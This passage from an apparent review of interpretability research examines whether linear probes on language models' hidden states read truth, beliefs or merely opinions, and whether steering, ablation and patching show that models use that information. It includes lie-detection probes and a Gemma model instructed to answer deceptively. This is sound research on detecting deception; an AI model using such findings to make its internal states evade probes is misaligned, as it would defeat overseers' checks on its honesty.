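$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

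The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's mistaken answers in Bob prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on the right answers in Alice prompts. The best method, a logistic regression on pairs of hidden states (one for each possible answer), recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

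On Bob prompts, probes on middle layers mostly followed the right answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The two kinds of probe look equally good on Alice prompts, so a researcher who picked the most accurate layer might choose a probe that follows the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC was above chance by at least 95% of the best layer's margin.

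This is strong evidence that a probe can read something other than the answer the model is about to give, but weaker evidence that it reads truth. In these models, the right answer is also what Alice would say, so a probe that had learned Alice's opinions would get the same score. Fine-tuning may also have made the probe's task easy, because the simplest way for a model to produce both behaviours may be to work out the right answer every time and alter it near the output when the prompt mentions Bob. A model that learned its errors from ordinary training text might never work out the right answer.

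### Searching for truth without labels

If labels bring in the labeller's mistakes, a natural response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which turns each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The method subtracts the average hidden state of each group, so that the final word itself is less of a distraction, and trains a linear probe to give the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Its loss for each question is

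$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The loss uses no labels. Its left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term penalises giving both a probability near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 62.8% accurate, or 67.2% with a cut-off set so that each of the two answers was given equally often. A logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so on that model the probe was not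 just decoding the answer the model was about to give.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) argues that nothing in this loss is specific to truth. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, can give the best possible loss. If $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions that have the property, and the reverse for the rest, both terms are zero for every question.

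A linear probe can't represent every such property on new questions. But with 600 training questions, one prompt each and 4,096-dimensional hidden states, Cover's count implies that it can divide the training questions into two groups in almost any way. Burns and colleagues used about nine prompts per question, which makes an arbitrary division harder. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their proof shows only that such probes exist, not that training finds them.

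One experiment added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Probes trained with the unsupervised method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, fell to chance at classifying the reviews, and many identified the random word perfectly. When the prompt instead included a character's opinion of the review, the probes predicted that opinion. In another test, the prompt described only a character's general attitude, in the same words every time, and nearly half of the probes still learned the character's view on the relevant topic. These experiments are the closest existing test of whether a probe decodes the truth or someone's opinion, and the unsupervised probes often failed.

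One reasonable reply is that one of the prompts said everyone always copied Alice's answers, so her opinion was arguably the right way to continue the text. Another is that, with a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result. In the method's favour, Mallen and colleagues also found that it rarely followed the model's output on Bob prompts, whereas probes trained with labels sometimes did.

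But when Mallen and colleagues trained the method on easy Alice prompts and tested it on hard Bob prompts, it recovered only 54% of the gap, less than any of the five kinds of probe trained with labels. The method's main attraction is that it can train on questions nobody can answer, but when they trained it on all the prompts, the share fell to 15%. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the method's assumption that knowledge will be the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know.

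### Whether "belief" is the right word

Burns and colleagues put "beliefs" and "knowledge" in quotation marks, and Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" as shorthand for information about the world in a model's weights. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann ask whether probes could measure beliefs in a fuller sense. They tested contrast-consistent search and an earlier probe trained with labels, and found that both failed on very basic variations, such as statements containing "not". A person who believes that Paris is in France will normally reject the statement that Paris is not in France, so a probe that classifies only one of these statements correctly is probably not measuring a belief.

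They also argue that these methods would be unlikely to succeed even if models had beliefs. A probe trained with labels learns from what researchers count as true, which may differ from what the model believes. Consistency doesn't distinguish beliefs from other features either, because whether most people would call a statement true is roughly as consistent under negation as whether it is true.

Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that language models lack beliefs. Some sceptics say that a system trained only to predict text can't have any. They reply that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, and they compare this to evolution, which selected only for survival and reproduction but still produced animals with beliefs. On their view, whether a particular model keeps track of what is true is an empirical question.

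Defenders of probing can answer that their results don't depend on what the decoded signal is called. Mallen and colleagues' probes recovered right answers that the models' outputs contradicted, which is useful under any name. But the name matters when someone uses such a result to claim that a model is lying. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, and a belief normally guides what its holder does. A signal that a probe can decode may not guide the model's behavior at all.

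## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can read the right answer from a hidden state even if the rest of the network doesn't use that signal. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the signal in the hidden state at one layer, run the remaining layers on the altered state, and check whether the output changes.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Let $\hat w$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of it to the hidden state:

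$$h' = h + \alpha \hat w$$

If a push towards "true" makes the network answer "true" more often, some later part of the network responds to that direction. The network may still not rely on the direction in ordinary runs, because the researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$, and a strong push can produce a hidden state that no real text would. If the push doesn't change the answers, the network may not use the signal, or the researcher may have picked the wrong direction, layer or strength.

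Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction, by projecting it out:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

The probe now gives every item the same score. If removing $\hat w$ worsens the output more than removing a random direction does, the network needed something along $\hat w$. If the output stays the same, the network didn't need that direction, but it may have the same information in another one.

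Patching copies a hidden state from a source run into a target run. If the target run then gives the source run's answer, the copied state was enough to produce it. But the whole vector contains much more than the probe reads. To test the probe's direction alone, researchers can copy only the component along it:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}) \cdot \hat w\big)\,\hat w$$

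A failed patch may mean that the information sits at another token, or that later layers overrule it.

The keys and cabinet example from the first section shows how much the result of an intervention depends on the choice of probe. The final hidden state was (1, 1, 1) for a plural subject and (−1, −1, 1) for a singular one, and the third readout, (0, 0.8, −0.5), used the second entry but not the first. A probe that reads only the first entry is always right, and so is a probe that adds the first two. These are the logit margins after each intervention, where a positive margin means "are".

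| Intervention | Margin before | After, probe on first entry | After, probe on both entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $3\hat w$ to the singular state | −1.3 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Project $\hat w$ out of the plural state | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Copy the component from the plural run into the singular run | −1.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |

With the first probe, a researcher would conclude from all three tests that the network doesn't use grammatical number. With the second, which is just as accurate, the researcher would correctly conclude that it does. (An L2 penalty favours the second probe here, because two medium weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.)

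### Removing a property completely

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues turned ablation into a systematic test called "amnesic probing". They erased a property from a model's hidden states and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. Their erasure method, which Ravfogel and colleagues had published a year earlier, trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats both steps on what is left until no linear probe beats chance. According to *Decodability is Not Causality*, they found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the property.

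Many researchers skip the repetition and remove a single direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether that is enough, using small four-layer networks of five designs trained on three tasks: the parity of a string of bits, the result of a series of permutations, and the nesting depth of brackets. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered hidden states. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's, so the answer could still be read from the remaining directions.

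When the direction was removed, a transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy on brackets, but no design lost more than 4.9% on parity or permutations. Because the answer remained decodable in both cases, these results don't show that the network needs the decoded answer for brackets, or that it doesn't need it for the other tasks.

Jiang then removed up to 100 of the probes' directions from hidden states with 128 entries, and compared the damage with removing the same number of random directions. On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations of task and design now lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 4%. On brackets, removing 100 random directions was also destructive, so removing 32 gives a fairer comparison. At that number, the transformer lost 83% with the probes' directions removed and 4% with random ones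 removed.

This is much better evidence that the networks use what the probes read, but the erasure was often incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations, some runs removed the maximum of 100 directions and a newly trained probe still beat chance. One design, the LSTM, lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy on parity even though a new probe was still 86% accurate. By Jiang's own standard, this shows that the network needed the removed directions but doesn't establish that it needed the parity information itself.

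In one run, the opposite happened. After 23 removals, a fresh probe for parity was at chance (51.4%), yet the network solved the task as well as before. The network may still have needed a decodable answer, because the fresh probe may have missed a signal that the output head could use. The removal was at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output head remain, and output heads are normally linear.

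Standardising the hidden states before training the probe can cause another false negative. To apply the probe's direction to the raw hidden state, the researcher divides each weight by that dimension's standard deviation, which gives large weights to dimensions that barely vary. In Mamba-130M, a pretrained model fine-tuned on parity, the resulting direction contained no more of the hidden states' variation than a random direction would. Removing it reduced the model's performance by 0.02%, while removing 256 directions reduced it by 89%.

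The layer where a probe is most accurate may also be the wrong place to intervene. When Jiang fine-tuned the same model on brackets, the probe reached its highest accuracy, 99.0%, at the last layer. Removing the probe's direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 points, while removing the probe's direction four layers earlier lowered it by 46 points.

### Features the probe reads and features that drive the output

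Even if a direction affects the output, much of what the probe reads along it may not. *Decodability is Not Causality* separated the two in Gemma-2-9B, which had instructions to answer deceptively when judging statements as true or false. The researchers used a probe for truth (AUROC 0.98) and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

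$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active it is. They ranked all 16,384 features twice, first by how closely each aligns with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and then by how strongly the margin between "True" and "False" responds to a small change in $f_i$. The top 100 features in each list had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Next they removed 16 features at a time by subtracting $f_i d_i$ for each one from the hidden state.

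| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The entire probe direction | 18.1% | not given |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the strongest effect on the margin, by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
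| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score three times as much as the features on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. So a researcher can't tell from the weights alone which features matter to the model. But the paper's title suggests a wider gap than this. The set that flipped 17.6% of answers also came from the probe, but unlike the aligned set, it was selected with account taken of how active each feature is. A feature that is rarely active can't contribute much, however well it aligns.

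The intervention also did not make the model honest. In a run with 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features evidently push the model towards "True", so removing them biases it towards "False". An intervention can therefore change the model's output without revealing an answer that the model was holding back.

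### Medical errors that steering did not correct

If a model's hidden states show that it is making a mistake, steering might correct the mistake. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested this on medical exam questions ("residual stream" is another name for the hidden states that each layer adds to). Llama-3.1-8B answered each question ten times with written reasoning. When at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", since the model could evidently answer the question.

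A probe applied at the end of the response distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is a weak result, because always choosing the larger class would score 66.7%, and the probe's average accuracy across the two classes was 62.3%. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct responses with 81.5% accuracy.

For steering, Liu took the difference between the mean hidden states of correct and failed responses, and added a multiple of it to the model's hidden states while the model answered 1,273 new questions. None of the 29 variants, which differed in direction, layer and strength, reliably improved accuracy. A typical one changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. In three conditions that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but the number that got worse was similar to or greater than the number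 that got better. The same code changed how often the model refused requests, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with computation the model needs for the task, but accepts that it could be part of correct reasoning itself.

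There is a simpler reason to expect fixed steering to fail. The probe detects errors rather than answers, and the steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. At the final layer the limitation is exact, apart from rescaling. If $d$ is the difference between the readout's rows for two answers, steering changes the margin from $h \cdot d$ to

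$$(h + \alpha v) \cdot d = h \cdot d + \alpha\, v \cdot d$$

Every margin shifts by the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the cut-off. That repair worked for the model that always answered YES. Steering at an earlier layer is more flexible, because the same change can affect later layers differently on different questions. But the failure of these 29 variants is only weak evidence about whether the model had the right answer available.

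An edit that depends on the hidden state did slightly better. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to adjust each hidden state, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. A majority vote over ten responses raised accuracy by 7.4 points without access to hidden states.

### The right word is readable, the wrong word comes out

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, by contrast, the probe reads the answer itself. Each prompt assigns a word, such as "apple", to one key and, after some filler text, assigns another, such as "banana", to a second key. After more filler, the model has to give the first key's word. The filler repeats the wrong word a dozen times. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 20% of the time. When it picked the wrong word from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on its final hidden state identified the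 right one 73.9% of the time.

That was the best of four results. With 512 tokens of filler, the figure was 39.0%. In a harder version, where a single key receives several words in turn and the question asks for the first, the figures were 35.4% and 12.4%. All four results are well above chance (2%), but in three of them the probe was wrong on most trials too.

The paper describes the answer as available but not used, and defines both terms with mutual information. If $V$ is the right word, $H$ the hidden state and $Y$ the candidate the model prefers, then

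$$I_{\text{avail}} = I(V;H), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(V;Y)$$

The second quantity measures how much the output reveals about the right answer, so it corresponds to what earlier sections call "expressed". It doesn't measure whether changing the signal would change the output. It can also be high for a model that is always wrong, because if there are only two candidates, the right answer is always the one the model didn't pick.

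For causal evidence, the researchers paired prompts that differed only in their filler, one with random tokens and one with the misleading repetitions. They copied the output of a single attention module or MLP from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measured how much of the lost margin $m$ came back:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

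A score of 1 means full recovery. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one late attention module scored 0.18 and the last MLP scored −0.20. In a small Gemma model, the best attention module scored 0.36. The paper concludes that late attention restores the right word and late MLPs corrupt it. The attention scores support the first claim. The second is harder to accept, because a negative score means that the right word did better with the corrupted run's MLP output than with the clean run's. That output therefore can't be what made the corrupted run worse.

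Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. But this puts a fresh copy of the answer near the question, so the result shows that the model can copy a nearby word, not that it could have used the trace the probe found.

### Writing the probe's answer into the hidden state

Park and colleagues did recover answers on multiple-choice questions. In addition to the "knowledge probe", which predicts the right option, they trained a "prediction probe" on the same hidden states to predict the option that the model would choose. For each item they then made the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe:

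$$h' = h + W_{p}\,(W_{p}^{\top} W_{p})^{-1}\,(z_{\text{know}} - z_{\text{pred}})$$

The columns of $W_p$ are the prediction probe's weight vectors, one per option, and $z_{\text{know}}$ and $z_{\text{pred}}$ are the two probes' scores for the options. For an invented example with a single yes-or-no score, suppose the prediction probe reads the first entry of the hidden state and the knowledge probe reads the second. In the state (−2, 1.5), the model is about to answer "no" although the knowledge probe's score indicates "yes". The formula changes the state to (1.5, 1.5).

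The table shows accuracy with this realignment at six layers, and with steering by one fixed vector for comparison.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ-Age | Qwen2.5-7B, BBQ-Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56.7% | 58.8% | 59.9% | 83.2% |
| Fixed steering | 62.3% | 61.1% | 65.8% | 84.3% |
| Realignment | 73.5% | 64.1% | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| Knowledge probe | 76.3% | 80.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |

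On TruthfulQA, realignment closed 86% of the gap between Llama's accuracy and the probe's, but only 25% of the gap for Qwen. Realignment did better than fixed steering in all four cases, as we would expect, because the change it makes can differ from question to question.

The change is specific to the question because the formula writes the knowledge probe's answer into the part of the hidden state that controls the output. A probe that computed the answer itself instead of reading it from the network would produce the same improvement, as would a probe given the answers from a key. A probe trained to pick a wrong option would presumably make the model choose that option. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network uses the prediction directions, but it doesn't test whether the network ever uses the knowledge directions.

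Results on other tasks suggest that the method does more than insert option labels. Directions from TruthfulQA, whose options are numbers, raised the agreement between model and probe by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, whose options are letters. The method also raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% when the model had to write its own answers. But most transfers between datasets helped little, and free-form accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.6% to 90.7%.

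### Patching from written reasoning into direct answers

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) reports the largest recovery so far. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave two models 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks. Each model answered each question once with written reasoning (a "chain of thought") and once directly. The researchers then copied the hidden state of each reasoning token, one at a time, into the last position of the direct prompt at the same late layer. They called a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17% of the states were recovering, and 96% of questions had at least one.

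They averaged each question's recovering states to get $c^+$ and its failed states to get $c^-$. Finally, they turned the direct prompt's hidden state $z$ to point in a direction built from the two, without changing its length:

$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-, \qquad z' = \lVert z \rVert \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
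| Direct prompt, turned towards $d$ | 85% | 86% |
| Direct prompt, turned towards $c^-$ | 9% | 16% |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the task's average $d$ | 46% | 50% |

The models wrote an average of 19 tokens with the question's own direction, compared with about 200 with written reasoning. They also correctly answered 64% and 70% of the questions they had gotten wrong both directly and with written reasoning.

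However, the researchers used the correct answers to decide which states were recovering. With about 185 states per question in Llama, some will succeed by luck. If each had a 2% chance and they were independent, at least one would succeed 98% of the time, though they are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower. Also, 22 of the 25 tasks have a fixed set of options, so states that happen to push the model towards each option may be easy to find. Turning towards the failed average is only a partial control, because that average mixes states that lead to different wrong answers or to none. The missing control is to choose one wrong option, build a direction from the states that produce it, and count how often the model then gives that option. If it did so 85% of the time, the main result would show how easily the model can be pushed towards an option.

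The method has not worked without the answer key. Using the average direction for a task gave no gain, and neither did training a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas report both results and leave better prediction to future work.

The results on mathematics questions are harder to explain by luck, since a guessed number is rarely right. But the models didn't answer these questions immediately. On GSM8K, Llama wrote 39 tokens on average, including short calculations such as adding $21 and $50. The direction apparently made the model start working on the problem, despite an instruction not to show any steps. This is evidence that the direct prompt suppressed an ability, not that the hidden state already contained the answer.

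### Why neither outcome settles the question

A successful intervention may create a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use. At the final layer, adding a large enough multiple of $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ makes a model output "are" after any prompt, even one with a singular subject. Cox and colleagues' steering experiments, in which some models produced made-up premises to fit their new answers, may be a subtler case.

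Copying only the probe's component doesn't entirely avoid the problem. As Jiang notes, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a patch can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. In an invented example, the first entry of a two-entry hidden state is 1 or −1 depending on the answer but doesn't affect the output. The second entry does affect the output but is always 0 in ordinary runs. A probe along (1, 1) is therefore always right in those runs. Copying its component from the state (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, so the output changes, even though the answer has no effect on the output in ordinary runs.

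A failed intervention is just as ambiguous. Marks and Tegmark intervened on two truth directions in LLaMA-2-13B, and one had about six times the effect of the other. Someone who tried only the weaker one might have concluded that the model hardly uses information about truth when it answers.

Hidden states can also affect behaviour without being linearly decodable, so decodability is neither sufficient nor necessary for use. In the earlier exclusive-or example, logistic regression can't tell whether the two entries differ. But if a later layer outputs "yes" when they do, changing the sign of either entry reverses the output every time. Liu cites a 2026 paper by Nadaf that reports steering without decodability in practice.

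### Whether "known but unused" makes sense

One objection to the phrase "known but unused" is that knowledge normally affects what its holder does. If no later layer responds to a signal, the signal is like a sentence in a library book. A reader can learn from it, but we wouldn't say that the library knows it. Information about the answer is nearly always present somewhere in a network, so if using it is what makes it knowledge, the phrase is close to a contradiction.

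The opposite argument is that people often know something but can use it only in some circumstances. Someone who can't recall a colleague's name may pick it out of a list immediately, and we say they knew it all along. Language models behave similarly in some experiments. Qwen2.5-3B named the right word 99.9% of the time with 128 tokens of misleading filler, but it was usually wrong with 256 tokens. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* describes this as a failure to route information to the output, which is reasonable if the same signal produces the answer in the shorter prompts.

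Both sides can be right, because "unused" may mean unused in one response or in every response. A model can know something and not use it in a particular response. But if a signal never affects any response, the only reason left to call it knowledge is that a probe can read it.

Researchers could test which of these applies in the two-key task. They could train a probe on the long prompts where the model fails, then remove what it reads from the short prompts where the model succeeds, refitting the probe until it can no longer decode anything. If this made the model fail on the short prompts more often than removing the same number of random directions did, the probe would have found a signal that the model uses when it can. If the model still succeeded, the probe was probably reading a leftover copy. None of these studies ran both steps on the same signal.
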